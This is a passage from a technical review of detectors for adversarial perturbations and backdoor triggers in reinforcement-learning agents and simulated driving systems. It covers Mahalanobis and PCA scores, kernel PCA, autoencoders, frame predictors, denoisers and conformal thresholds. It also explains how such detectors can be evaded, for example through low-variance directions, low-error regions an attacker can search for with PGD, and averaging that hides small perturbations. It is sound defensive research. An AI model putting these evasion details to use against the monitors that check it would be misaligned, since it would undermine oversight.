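Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that the detector is effective against random noise, adversarial perturbations and out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike anything the agent met in training) in classical control tasks, simulated driving and Atari games. Adversarial perturbations are harder to detect than the other two because an attacker can try many and keep one whose features look ordinary. Under the Gaussian assumption, D² follows a chi-square distribution, which gives the defender a threshold. Another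 version uses conformal inference, which replaces that assumption with a comparison against distances from clean data.

They also found that components with low variance help detection. This is a reason for caution about reducing 512 features to 50, because PCA discards the 462 components with the least variance. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) reached a related conclusion about image classifiers, that the distance performs so well because of information in the features that is not useful for classification. It may be that an attack has to shift the features in the directions that determine the output, where clean features already vary a lot, but is detectable because it also shifts them in directions where clean features vary little. If so, the residual or the full Mahalanobis distance should detect attacks better than T.

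### Eleven detectors on a simulated motorway

In *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues compared PCA with ten other detectors on the same features. Their agent, also trained with PPO, drives on a simulated motorway. It observes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The detectors take as input all 512 activations from the network's two hidden layers, which have 256 units each.

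The attacker used PGD with a limit on the ℓ2 norm in three targeted attacks, which made the car brake constantly, accelerate constantly, or swerve between lanes. Pintor and colleagues took one random time step from each of 1,500 clean episodes and from each of 1,000 episodes per attack. They fitted every detector on 500 of the clean samples and tested it on the other 1,000 and on the attacked ones. Taking one step per episode keeps nearly identical neighbouring frames from ending up in both the fitting data and the test data, a common flaw in such tests.

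PCA had an AUROC of 1.00 on all three attacks, and so did seven other detectors, including several based on nearest neighbours. The isolation forest reached 0.99, the minimum covariance determinant reached 0.94, and a method that uses a separate histogram for each feature reached 0.90 to 0.91.

These figures apply only to perturbations of length 3.0, the largest in the experiment. This is a very large change, because every input lies between 0 and 1. If the observation lists five vehicles with four numbers each, a perturbation of this length can move all 20 numbers by 0.67, two thirds of their range. The experiment also used perturbations as small as 0.5, but there are no AUROC figures for any length below 3.0. A test of how many crashes the detector prevents included the smaller perturbations, but it used a one-class support vector machine instead of PCA. Eight of the eleven detectors had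 perfect scores, which is better evidence that the attack was conspicuous than that any particular detector is best.

Pintor and colleagues suggest that the minimum covariance determinant may have done worse because the features have skewed distributions, which would break its Gaussian assumption. Too little data could also explain the result, in which case it would not count against Mahalanobis distances themselves. After centring, 500 samples span at most 499 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 13 of the 512 directions. The covariance matrix then has no inverse. The usual substitute, a pseudo-inverse, gives those directions no weight, so an attack can shift the features along them without raising the score. MDX avoids this problem by reducing the dimensionality of the features first.

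### What PyOD's PCA detector computes

All eleven detectors came from PyOD, a Python library for finding outliers, with its default settings. The PCA detector in that library does not compute the reconstruction error. The code, by Zhao, in *Source code for pyod.models.pca*, adds up a weighted distance for each component:

score(x) = ‖x − u₁‖/w₁ + ‖x − u₂‖/w₂ + …

Here *x* is the feature vector, standardised so that every feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the clean data. The uᵢ are the principal directions, and wᵢ is the share of the variance that direction *i* explains. PDM Labs' *pdmlabs.method.pca tsb* describes the same score as a distance to "the hyperplane constructed by the selected eigenvectors". But the calculation treats each direction uᵢ as a point and measures how far *x* is from it, as the corresponding line in Skyline's *Source code for custom_algorithms.pca* shows.

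Each uᵢ has length 1, so by the triangle inequality every distance ‖x − uᵢ‖ is within 1 of ‖x‖, the length of *x*. With 512 standardised features, the average squared length of a clean vector is 512, so a typical length is about 22.6. The distances in the sum are therefore nearly equal, and their weights are the same for every observation. As a result, the score ranks observations almost exactly by ‖x‖, their distance from the clean mean, and can reverse the order of two observations only if their lengths differ by less than 2.

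The score is therefore neither the residual nor T. The defaults, listed in KDnuggets' *An Overview of Outlier Detection Methods from PyOD* (2019), leave the number of components unset, so PCA would keep every component it can and there would be no residual to compute. The AUROC of 1.00 shows that the attacks pushed the activations far from their average, but not that they pushed them out of the clean subspace. A defender could have got practically the same result without PCA by standardising the features and measuring the length of the vector.

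### Kernel PCA

Evidence from image classification suggests that the true residual is often a weak score in feature space. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) start from an earlier finding that the residual of a classifier's last hidden features, used alone, separates familiar from unfamiliar images poorly. They attribute this to the flat subspace, because the two groups of features are not linearly separable. Kernel PCA addresses this by applying a nonlinear function to the features before ordinary PCA.

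They propose two such functions. The simpler one, CoP, divides each feature vector by its length before the PCA. An invented example that ignores centring shows how this could help. A clean image activates the network strongly and has a feature vector of length 20. Its residual, the part outside the clean subspace, is 0.05 of that length, or 1.0. An unfamiliar image activates the network weakly and has a feature vector of length 4. Its residual is 0.2 of that length, or 0.8, so the clean image looks more suspicious. After division by the lengths, the residuals are 0.05 and 0.2, and the unfamiliar image correctly looks more suspicious.

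The other method, CoRP, adds a second step that computes *M* new features from the normalised vector, each of the form cos(ωᵢ · z + bᵢ) with a random direction ωᵢ and a random offset bᵢ. With enough features, the suitably scaled inner product of two mapped vectors is close to the Gaussian function exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²). Vectors that were close together stay similar, while distant ones become almost perpendicular, so a flat subspace of the new features can follow a curved cluster of the old ones. Using random features also avoids comparing all pairs of training examples, as kernel PCA usually must. Fang and colleagues found that the Gaussian function detected unfamiliar images very badly when the vectors were not normalised first.

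Normalising, however, prevents CoP from detecting an attack that changes only the length of the feature vector and not its direction, because the score stays the same. PyOD's default score depends almost entirely on length, so it would change greatly under that attack.

### Kernel PCA on driving agents

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (February 2026) tried both methods on attacks against the cameras of simulated self-driving cars. The attacker cannot query the driving system or read its weights. Poltergeist blurs the images by using sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser, SNAL adds small changes that resemble ghost objects, and ESIA creates coloured strips through electromagnetic interference. The two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, learned to drive by imitating recorded expert driving, not by reinforcement learning. The detection experiment used images from Transfuser's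 drives.

Each detector classified images as clean or as altered by one of the three attacks. These results are for CoP; those for CoRP were nearly identical.

| Type of image | Labelled correctly | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7% | 0.503 |
| Poltergeist (blur) | 100% | 1.0 |
| SNAL (ghost objects) | 0% | 0.5 |
| ESIA (coloured strips) | 100% | 0.627 |

CoP's score of 100% on the blurred ESIA images is worthless because it also gave the ESIA label to every SNAL image and to 99.3% of the clean images. With so many false alarms, a car could not rely on it to decide when to stop.

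The AUCs appear to come from the detector's final labels, not from the reconstruction errors, so they describe only one choice of thresholds. For ESIA, the detector caught all the attacks but wrongly labelled 74.7% of the other images as ESIA. The average of its true positive rate (1) and true negative rate (0.253) is 0.627, which matches the reported AUC, and the other rows follow the same pattern. A different threshold might have separated ESIA from clean images better, but a two-dimensional plot of the mapped features is more direct evidence against this. In the plot, the blurred images partly separate from the clean ones, while the SNAL and ESIA images are mixed in with them.

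SNAL was harmful even though CoP missed it completely. On the single test route, Transfuser's driving score was 100 without an attack and between 1 and 60 under six settings of SNAL. Blurring every frame lowered the score further, to 0.13, but a human would notice the blur more easily than the other attacks.

Sahu and colleagues' detector, also called AD², labelled every test image correctly. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras and two successive moments. It also trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same three attacks, whereas kernel PCA learns only from clean data, so we can't tell from this comparison how AD² would handle an attack it wasn't trained on.

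## Autoencoders and their reconstruction error

Kernel PCA bends the data with a nonlinear function that somebody chose in advance, whereas an autoencoder learns one from clean observations. In the middle of the network is a narrow layer, the bottleneck. The encoder *g* turns an observation of *D* readings into a code of *d* numbers, one for each bottleneck unit, and the decoder *h* turns the code back into *D* readings. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to minimise the average squared error on *n* clean observations:

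loss = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − h(g(sᵢ))‖²

At run time, the detector passes each new observation *s* through the network and compares it with the reconstruction ŝ = h(g(s)). *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) defines the usual score as the mean squared error (MSE), the squared length of *s* − ŝ divided by the number of readings. Using this score to flag adversarial observations assumes that a network trained on clean data will reconstruct everything else worse. The training loss does not enforce this, because it has no term for observations outside the clean data.

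### A linear autoencoder learns the PCA subspace

Most neural networks apply a nonlinear function to each layer's output. Without these functions, an autoencoder with *d* bottleneck units is a linear map that passes the data through *d* dimensions. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the map with the lowest squared error is the projection onto the first *d* principal directions. They also proved that the error has no suboptimal local minima, because every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle point, from which moving in some direction still reduces the error.

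The clean data for the car with three readings has variances 4, 1 and 0.01 along its principal directions. If the autoencoder has two bottleneck units and uses both, the gradient can be zero only when the network keeps exactly two of the three directions. The average squared error is then the variance of the dropped direction. The only minimum is the PCA solution, which drops the direction with variance 0.01.

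Baldi and Hornik point out that the error on a new observation is its distance from the subspace spanned by the leading principal components. A fully trained linear autoencoder therefore gives the same scores as the PCA residual and misses the same attacks. Its weights can differ considerably from PCA's, since multiplying the code by any invertible matrix and undoing this in the decoder leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Each bottleneck unit usually encodes a mixture of several principal components.

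### What a nonlinear network adds

Suppose we record a car's steering angle x₁, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the extra power x₂ it needs to hold its speed while turning. On clean drives x₂ = x₁², and all steering angles are equally common. The data lies on a curve, so one number is enough to describe each observation.

PCA with one direction uses the steering axis, where the variance is larger, and reconstructs every x₂ as its mean, 1/3. A nonlinear autoencoder can do better with a single bottleneck unit. In the ideal case, its encoder outputs the steering angle *c* and its decoder returns (*c*, *c*²).

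| Observation | On the curve? | PCA residual | Autoencoder error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | yes | 0.33 | 0 |
| (1, 0.33) | no | 0 | 0.67 |

PCA gives its lowest score to the only impossible observation. A second direction would not help, since PCA would then reconstruct every point in the plane perfectly.

The same small perturbation can be visible at one point of the curve and nearly invisible at another. If an attacker adds (0.1, 0.2) to (0, 0), the ideal autoencoder returns (0.1, 0.01), an error of 0.19. Added to (1, 1), the perturbation runs almost along the curve, and the error is only 0.01. For a small perturbation δ, the residual changes from *r* to approximately

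r + (I − J) δ

where J is the matrix of the autoencoder's first derivatives at the true observation. In PCA, J is the projection onto the clean subspace and is the same everywhere. In a nonlinear autoencoder it varies with the state, so a perturbation has no single off-subspace fraction.

### Too narrow or too flexible

A narrow bottleneck forces the network to leave out some information, and because the loss is an average over observations, training tends to leave out what is rare. Suppose that one more bottleneck unit could reduce the squared error either by 0.1 on observations from ordinary drives or by 50 on observations from drives in snow, which make up one in a thousand. The improvement in snow would lower the average loss by only 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary drives, so training uses the unit for ordinary drives. The reconstruction error in snow then stays high, and the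 car raises false alarms whenever it snows.

A network that is too flexible causes missed attacks. In the extreme case, it copies its input, so J is the identity matrix and perturbations do not change the residual. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes the same dilemma in choosing the code size *d*, because a code that is too large can memorise the input and one that is too small loses essential information.

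Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, give a geometric account of both failures. They consider clean data made up of several groups, each lying in its own subspace. If a linear network reconstructs every group exactly, it must also reconstruct every sum of observations from different groups, including sums that never occur in clean data. They call this join blindness, after the join, the smallest flat subspace that contains all the groups. A network with too little capacity may keep mainly the directions that all the groups share and lose what is specific to each. They call this meet preference.

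Suppose each observation is a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* is the pressure on a car's accelerator and *b* is the pressure on its brake, both from 0 to 1. On clean drives, at least one of them is always zero. PCA with two directions reconstructs every pair exactly, including those with both pedals pressed hard. If every pressure is equally common and the pedals are used equally often, PCA with one direction reconstructs full acceleration, (1, 0), as (0.75, −0.25). But it reconstructs (0.25, 0.25) with zero error, even though that pair never occurs on clean drives.

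A nonlinear network needs only one bottleneck unit, *c* = *a* − *b*, and the decoder

(max(*c*, 0), max(−*c*, 0))

The function max(*c*, 0) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the most common nonlinear function in neural networks. This autoencoder reconstructs all clean observations exactly, but it turns the impossible observation (0.6, 0.5) into (0.1, 0), an error of length 0.71. A network with two bottleneck units that copied both readings would also have a training loss of zero, but it would be useless as a detector because it would copy impossible observations exactly too. A low loss on clean data is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder is a useful detector.

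Yamaç and colleagues tested how an autoencoder's capacity affects anomaly detection on handwritten digits from MNIST, with 4, 5 and 7 as normal and the other digits as anomalies. Widening the bottleneck from 2 units to 9 raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, so the smaller network had been too narrow. The wider network still reconstructed the digit 1 well, although its training data contained no 1s. Adding a second autoencoder to reconstruct the first one's codes did not improve detection further, because the second could copy the codes.

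Their remedy adds artificial perturbations during training. If s̃ is a perturbed version of the clean input *s*, ŝ is the network's reconstruction of s̃, and *d* here measures distance, the extra loss is

d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α·d(s̃, s) − d(ŝ, s̃))

The first part pulls the reconstruction towards the clean input *s*. The second pushes it away from the perturbed input s̃ until its distance from s̃ is at least α times the distance between *s* and s̃. An autoencoder that copied s̃ would incur both penalties.

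Another experiment tested how well the reconstruction error of networks trained on sharp photographs could detect damaged ones. One of the networks was a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over possible codes for each input instead of a single code.

| Damage | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, VAE | AUROC, with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
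| Blur | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Rain | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Underwater | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.97 |

The plain autoencoder was too flexible. It reconstructed both sharp and strongly blurred photographs with a typical error of less than a fifth of one brightness level out of 255. The VAE failed because it lost fine detail. Strongly blurred photographs have less detail to lose, so its typical error was only 4 brightness levels on them, compared with about 11 on sharp ones. As a result, blurred photographs looked more normal than sharp ones.

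The extra loss helped even against rain and underwater colours, which were not among the training perturbations. But those perturbations included noise and artificial blur, so this detector no longer learned from clean data alone. None of these photographs contained an adversarial perturbation. Noise, on which the detector scored perfectly, is perhaps the closest to a gradient-based attack, but FGSM changes pixels much less than visible noise does and follows the policy's gradient.

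### Low error far from the clean data

The pedal autoencoder also reconstructs (50, 0) exactly, although the accelerator never goes beyond 1. PCA has the same problem because its subspace extends without limit, and Bouman and Heskes show that nonlinear autoencoders often have it too. Beyond the edge of the clean data, the same ReLUs tend to stay active, so the network behaves like a linear map. When they trained autoencoders with a one-unit bottleneck on points scattered around the curve x₂ = x₁², the regions of almost perfect reconstruction continued in straight lines well past the data.

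Replacing the ReLUs with sigmoid functions, which level off for large inputs, mostly stopped the low-error regions from extending outwards. However, when the clean data formed two separate clusters, a band of low error appeared between them.

Their image experiments used the digits 4, 5 and 7 and a bottleneck of two units, far too narrow to copy a 784-pixel image. They searched the plane of possible codes for a region of low error and decoded a point from it. The resulting image resembled no particular digit, but its reconstruction error was 0.014. The lowest error for any training image was 8.47, so any threshold that accepts a training image would also accept the decoded one.

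An attacker with a small perturbation budget ε may be unable to reach such an image from a real one, so this experiment does not show that small perturbations can evade the detector. The flaw matters more for backdoor triggers, which can be large. It is hard to rule out by testing. How easy it was to find depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and low-error regions sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and reappeared after the next. For larger networks, Bouman and Heskes suggest searching for such inputs with PGD before relying on the detector.

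*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls this problem outlier reconstruction and states that, ideally, the error should be higher for inputs that are less probable under the training data. One remedy is to model the codes as well. DAGMM, an anomaly detector from 2018, fits a mixture of Gaussians to the codes and the reconstruction error together, much as the Mahalanobis distance combines T with the residual. An accelerator reading of 50 would then stand out by its code. But Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code do not always reveal anomalies, because an anomaly can have the same code as a normal input.

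### Averages and maxima

Even if an autoencoder removes a perturbation perfectly, the detection score can be useless, depending on how the detector combines the errors of the separate readings. For example, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.003 might be added to a game frame of 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If the reconstruction is the clean frame, every pixel differs from the input by 0.003, so the MSE is 0.000009.

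Now suppose there is no attack, but the network fails to draw a four-pixel ball that differs from the background by 0.5. The MSE is 4 × 0.25 / 7,056, or about 0.00014, sixteen times as large. If the network draws the ball in some frames and not in others, the normal variation in the score hides the attack.

This variation matters, not the small size of 0.000009 in itself. Errors in games tend to be concentrated on small moving objects. If the clean errors were instead small and independent from pixel to pixel, averaging thousands of them would give a very steady score, and even a tiny rise could be visible.

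A maximum-norm score takes the largest error on any single reading, which helps when an attacker concentrates the change. For a robot with 376 readings, changing one of them by 0.15 adds only 0.00006 to the MSE but produces a maximum error of 0.15, if the network reconstructs the true value. The maximum norm does not help with the game frame, where the attack gives a maximum error of 0.003 and the missing ball gives 0.5. If the attacker can change each reading by at most ε, the detector needs clean errors well below ε on every reading.

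The more readings there are, the more likely one of them is to have a large error by chance. If the clean errors are independent and Gaussian, a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 3.4 standard deviations with 17 readings and 4.2 with 376. A compromise is to average the largest few errors. *Tensor-to-Tensor Models with Fast Iterated Sum Features* (2025) averages the ten largest values in a 28-by-28 map of errors, which it computes on features extracted from each image.

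A small perturbation can also produce a large error by changing the code. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* (2020) describes this with FGSM attacks on a perception network. The perturbed images had codes in a different region from the clean ones, so the decoder's outputs differed clearly from the inputs. In the residual formula, this corresponds to a large Jδ. An autoencoder that is sensitive to the attack can therefore be a good detector, but a perturbation aimed at the policy may not shift the autoencoder's code.

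### Predicting the frame instead

An autoencoder can copy a perturbation because it receives the perturbed observation. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents an early detector for reinforcement learning that avoids this by predicting the current frame only from several previous frames and the agent's actions. An attacker may have perturbed the previous frames too, but Lin and colleagues argue that those perturbations target the policy and have little effect on the predictor.

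The detector then runs the policy on both the received frame and the predicted frame, and adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. If the policy gives "up" and "down" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the received frame but 0.2 and 0.8 on the predicted one, the score is 1.4 out of 2. Comparing actions instead of pixels avoids the problem with averages. A pixel change of 0.003 raises the score by however much it shifts the action probabilities, and a badly predicted background adds nothing if the policy ignores it.

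Lin and colleagues tested the detector on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They attacked half of the time steps with FGSM, an iterative version of it or a stronger optimisation-based method, all limited to ε = 0.003. For comparison, they trained an autoencoder on the same amount of data, with the same architecture except for the part that processes actions. The predictor had better precision and recall curves in all five games.

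This comparison changed more than one thing, since only the predictor received the actions and only the autoencoder received the current frame. The predictor may also have had a better scoring method, because Lin and colleagues do not say how they computed a score from the autoencoder's output. They cite MagNet, a defence for image classifiers, but do not specify whether they compared pixels or actions. If they compared pixels, the autoencoder may have done worse because of the averaging problem and not because reconstruction is worse than prediction.

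They also counted an attack as a positive case only if it changed the agent's action. This is reasonable for a defender who cares about harm, but it favors scores based on actions. If they treated unsuccessful attacks as clean, any that a pixel-based detector flagged would have counted as false positives and lowered its precision.

The predictor has to be accurate. In Pong, Lin and colleagues compared versions saved at six points between 40,000 and 640,000 training steps, and the more accurate versions detected attacks better. They trained the predictor on a million frames per game. They expect the method to suit games and controlled indoor robots better than open environments. In an open environment, a real event that can't be predicted from the previous frames, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, could be mistaken for an attack.

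### A recurrent detector for robots

Xiong and colleagues give their detector both the current observation and the history. For their simulated robots, they combine a VAE with gated recurrent units (GRUs), layers that carry a running summary from one time step to the next. The history lets the detector flag an observation that would be ordinary on its own but could not have followed the previous one, such as one showing a leg suddenly at the other end of its swing.

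At each step, the encoder's GRU takes in the new observation and updates its summary. Two linear layers then produce a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and the network samples each number from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and variance. The decoder, another GRU followed by a linear layer, turns the code into a reconstruction.

The training loss has two parts. One is the reconstruction error. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the code's distribution is from a reference distribution called the prior. If a code number has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior has mean *m* and variance 1, the divergence is

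½ (σ² + (μ − m)² − 1 − ln σ²)

This limits how much information the code can carry. Without it, the network could shrink σ to almost zero and spread the means far apart, making the code as precise as an ordinary autoencoder's.

A standard VAE fixes the prior mean *m* at zero. Xiong and colleagues let the network learn *m* from the observations, following an earlier detector for a robot that feeds people. A running robot's codes can differ between phases of its stride. If *m* is zero, a code number with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 has a divergence of 4.5, so training pulls its mean towards zero, which makes the reconstruction worse. If *m* is also 3, the divergence is zero. However, a prior that could follow the code anywhere would put no limit on the means, and the detector would again become more flexible.

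The maximum-norm score suits these robots better than it would suit game frames, because the robots have between 11 and 376 readings and the attacker may change each reading by up to ε, which ranges from 0.075 to 0.15. In HalfCheetah, where ε is 0.15, a detector that reconstructs every reading of the true observation to within 0.05 would show an error of at least 0.10 whenever the attacker changes any reading by the full 0.15.

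The detector needs much more data than PCA does. Xiong and colleagues recorded 10,000 clean runs of 1,000 observations for each of the three simpler robots and twice as many for the other two, which gives at least 10 million observations per robot. They trained the detector's weights only on clean runs, but they needed attacked observations to tune the thresholds for few missed attacks and a high F1. With those thresholds, the detector missed very few attacks. They chose a recurrent autoencoder because it had worked well on other anomalies, and they did not compare it with PCA or with an autoencoder that processes one observation at a time. The results therefore do not show how much the recurrence, the learned prior or the maximum norm contributes.

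### Detecting and repairing

The detector's reconstruction can't reliably replace an attacked observation, because the detector was not trained to undo attacks. Xiong and colleagues train a separate denoiser to do this. It has the same architecture as the detector, but its input may be an attacked observation and its target is always the true one.

Attacks that need only the policy or an estimate of future reward can produce attacked observations offline. One of the two they used searches for the perturbation that most changes the policy's action, and the other searches for the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated future reward. They used two more attacks, which require interaction with the environment, only for testing.

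Against the attack that changes the action most, the denoised observations were off by an average of 0.02 to 0.06 per reading, or 15% to 41% of ε. The policy therefore still acts on a slightly wrong observation, but the remaining error is less closely aligned with the harmful direction.

Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tried a simpler version of this repair that uses an ordinary autoencoder, with no detector and no history. They trained the autoencoder on perturbed observations left over from the agent's training. The table shows average returns under an attack that tries to maximize the change in the agent's action probabilities. The attacker did not know about the autoencoder.

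| Task | No attack or denoiser | Attack | Attack with denoiser | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,859 | 454 | 1,766 | 20% |
| Hopper | 3,476 | 1,570 | 1,729 | 8% |
| Walker2d | 6,242 | 3,700 | 4,374 | 27% |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 638 | 949 | 86% |
| Reacher | −3.68 | −32.31 | −21.80 | 37% |

Except on the pendulum, which has only four readings, the denoiser recovered well under half of the loss. It also processed every observation when there was no attack, which lowered the average return in Ant from 6,859 to 6,002. A detector that switches the denoiser on only after an alarm can avoid most of that drop.

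An autoencoder did far better than the PCA projection, which had mostly failed against the backdoor triggers in mobile-network telemetry. Uddin and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover inputs from corrupted versions, only on clean windows. Its bottleneck had 24 units, similar to the 20 directions they kept in PCA. They then gave the policy the reconstruction of every window. These are the shares of the lost return each method recovered when the attacker applied the full trigger.

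| Attack | PCA projection | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, then projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Q-Incept | 0.1% | 96.0% | 93.8% |
| SleeperNets | 22.1% | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| BadRL | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The codes were similar in size, so the nonlinearity is the obvious explanation for the difference, although the denoising training may also have contributed. Adding the projection afterwards had little effect.

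High recovery is easier to achieve in this task than it sounds, because one of the agent's two actions is harmful and always penalised, so the other, maintaining the quality of service, is practically always right. If the policy maintains quality on an average clean window, a defence that replaced every observation with that window would also recover nearly all the return, while removing all information about the network. The autoencoder did not remove all of it, but its mean squared error on clean validation data was 0.124. Each reading has a variance of 1, so the autoencoder lost about an eighth of the normal variation.

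The paper gives no AUROC for the autoencoder's reconstruction error, only for the PCA residual and the classifier trained on labelled triggers. If the autoencoder restores something close to the true window, its error on a triggered window should be roughly the trigger itself, so the error could be a good way to detect triggers. But an MSE of 0.124 over 160 readings means that even clean windows have an error vector with a typical length of 4.5. Whether triggers stand out against that depends on their size and on how much the clean errors vary, and Uddin and colleagues report neither.

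## Setting the threshold on clean rollouts

The defender needs a threshold to turn a score into an alarm. Usually only clean scores are available for setting it, so the defender can control the false-positive rate (FPR) but not the share of attacks that go undetected.

### Quantiles and formulas

The simplest threshold is an empirical quantile. A defender who has 2,000 clean scores and wants an FPR of 1% sorts the scores and puts the threshold just below the 20 largest. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but the threshold depends on a few extreme scores. For an FPR of 0.1%, only two scores would lie above it.

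If the defender assumes that the data is Gaussian, a formula can set the threshold using all of it. The squared Mahalanobis distance over *k* components is then a sum of *k* squared standard normal variables, which follows the chi-square distribution with *k* degrees of freedom. With 50 components, the squared distance has a mean of 50 and exceeds 67.5 for 5% of clean observations and 76.2 for 1%.

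The squared PCA residual is also a sum of squares, but each discarded direction has its own variance, so the chi-square table does not apply directly. The statisticians J. Edward Jackson and Govind Mudholkar published an approximation in 1979. Let θᵢ be the sum of the *i*-th powers of the discarded variances, λ_{d+1}ⁱ + … + λ_Dⁱ, and let *z* be the normal quantile for the chosen FPR (2.326 for 1%). The limit for the squared residual is

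Q = θ₁ · [1 + z√(2θ₂h²)/θ₁ + θ₂h(h − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h), with h = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²)

The approximation works because the squared residual raised to the power *h* is nearly normal. In the car with three readings, PCA discards one direction with variance 0.01, so *h* is 1/3 and Q, the threshold on the squared residual, is 0.0659. The threshold on the residual is the square root of Q, 0.257, close to the exact value of 0.258.

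The formula is less reliable when the noise is not Gaussian, especially for small FPRs. If the noise in that direction had the same variance but followed a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, about 2.1% of clean observations would exceed the 1% threshold and about 1.1% would exceed the 0.1% threshold.

### The conformal rule

Conformal prediction adjusts the empirical quantile for the limited number of scores. The defender computes *n* scores on clean data held out from fitting and sets the threshold to the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where α is the target FPR and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score.

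The rule assumes that the held-out scores and the new clean score are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 1%.

That 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have collected. If the scores are independent, the FPR from any one set follows a beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, so about 95% of sets would give an FPR between 0.5% and 1.7%. With 99 scores, the threshold is the largest score, and the standard deviation of the FPR is about as large as its mean. With fewer than 99, no finite threshold can guarantee an average FPR of 1% or less.

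The correction matters most for small sets. With ten scores and α = 10%, an uncorrected 90% quantile might be the ninth smallest score, which a new score exceeds with probability 2/11, or about 18%. The conformal rule uses the tenth smallest, which lowers the probability to about 9%.

### Neighbouring steps and whole episodes

The steps of one episode are not independent. If an odd-looking truck raises the score of a clean camera image, the next image will probably have a high score too. As an extreme case, suppose the score changes only every 20 steps. A rollout of 1,000 steps then contains only 50 different values, and at α = 1% the conformal rule sets the threshold to the largest of them. A fresh clean score exceeds it with a probability of 1/51, or about 2%, twice the target. The standard deviation of the FPR is 1.9 points, much larger than it would be with independent steps.

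Pintor and colleagues avoided this problem by taking one random step from each clean episode, but the resulting threshold still applies to single steps. In their crash test they set the FPR at 10%, and the detector can check every step of an episode, which can last up to 40 steps. If false alarms were independent, 98.5% of clean 40-step drives would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster, but we can't determine how much lower from the scores of isolated steps.

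A defender can instead treat each episode as one data point and use its highest score. With 99 clean episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of the 99 maxima. A new clean episode causes a false alarm only if its maximum exceeds this threshold, which would place it among the five highest of the 100 maxima. The probability of this is at most 5%. The episodes have to be exchangeable, but the steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way.

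Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) prove this bound in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, for detectors that predict when a robot will fail at its task. They had only ten calibration rollouts for each of their two real-world tasks. With ten rollouts, a constant threshold can guarantee the bound only for α of at least 1/11 (9.1%). They average their results over ten targets from 1% to 10%, and only the 10% target is above this limit. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also uses rollout maxima, with a plain 90% quantile that it describes as split conformal prediction. Without the *n* + 1 correction, the bound holds only approximately.

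Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested such a threshold on surgical robots in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*. They calibrated a failure detector on 19 successful rollouts per task with α = 5%, so each threshold was the largest of the 19 rollouts' maximum scores. Using the robot's wrist camera, the detector raised false alarms in 2 of 80 new successful episodes, or 2.5%. Across four training seeds, the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. This spread is unsurprising, because even a fixed detector's false-alarm rate at a single threshold would have a standard deviation of 4.8 points across different sets of 19 independent calibration episodes.

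They calibrated only on successful episodes, which makes sense for detecting failures but not for detecting attacks. An agent sometimes fails without being attacked, and an attack detector should not flag those failures. In the needle-pickup task, the robot succeeded in only 10 of 20 undisturbed attempts. Across all tasks, the wrist-camera detector flagged 87.8% of natural failures. If that rate applied to needle pickup, an attack detector calibrated the same way would raise false alarms in over 40% of clean episodes. Its calibration set should therefore include every clean episode, successful or not.

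Some detectors raise an alarm only after the score has stayed high for a while. The same method works if the defender summarises each episode by the lowest threshold that would have produced no alarm. *OGAM* (2026), a monitor for robots that follow written instructions, does this for a rule with a two-second burn-in and a three-second persistence requirement.

### Thresholds that change over time

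A single threshold can miss attacks if clean scores follow a pattern over the episode. Suppose clean scores are around 1 while a car waits at a junction and around 3 while it crosses. With a constant threshold of 4, an attack could double the score while the car waits without causing an alarm.

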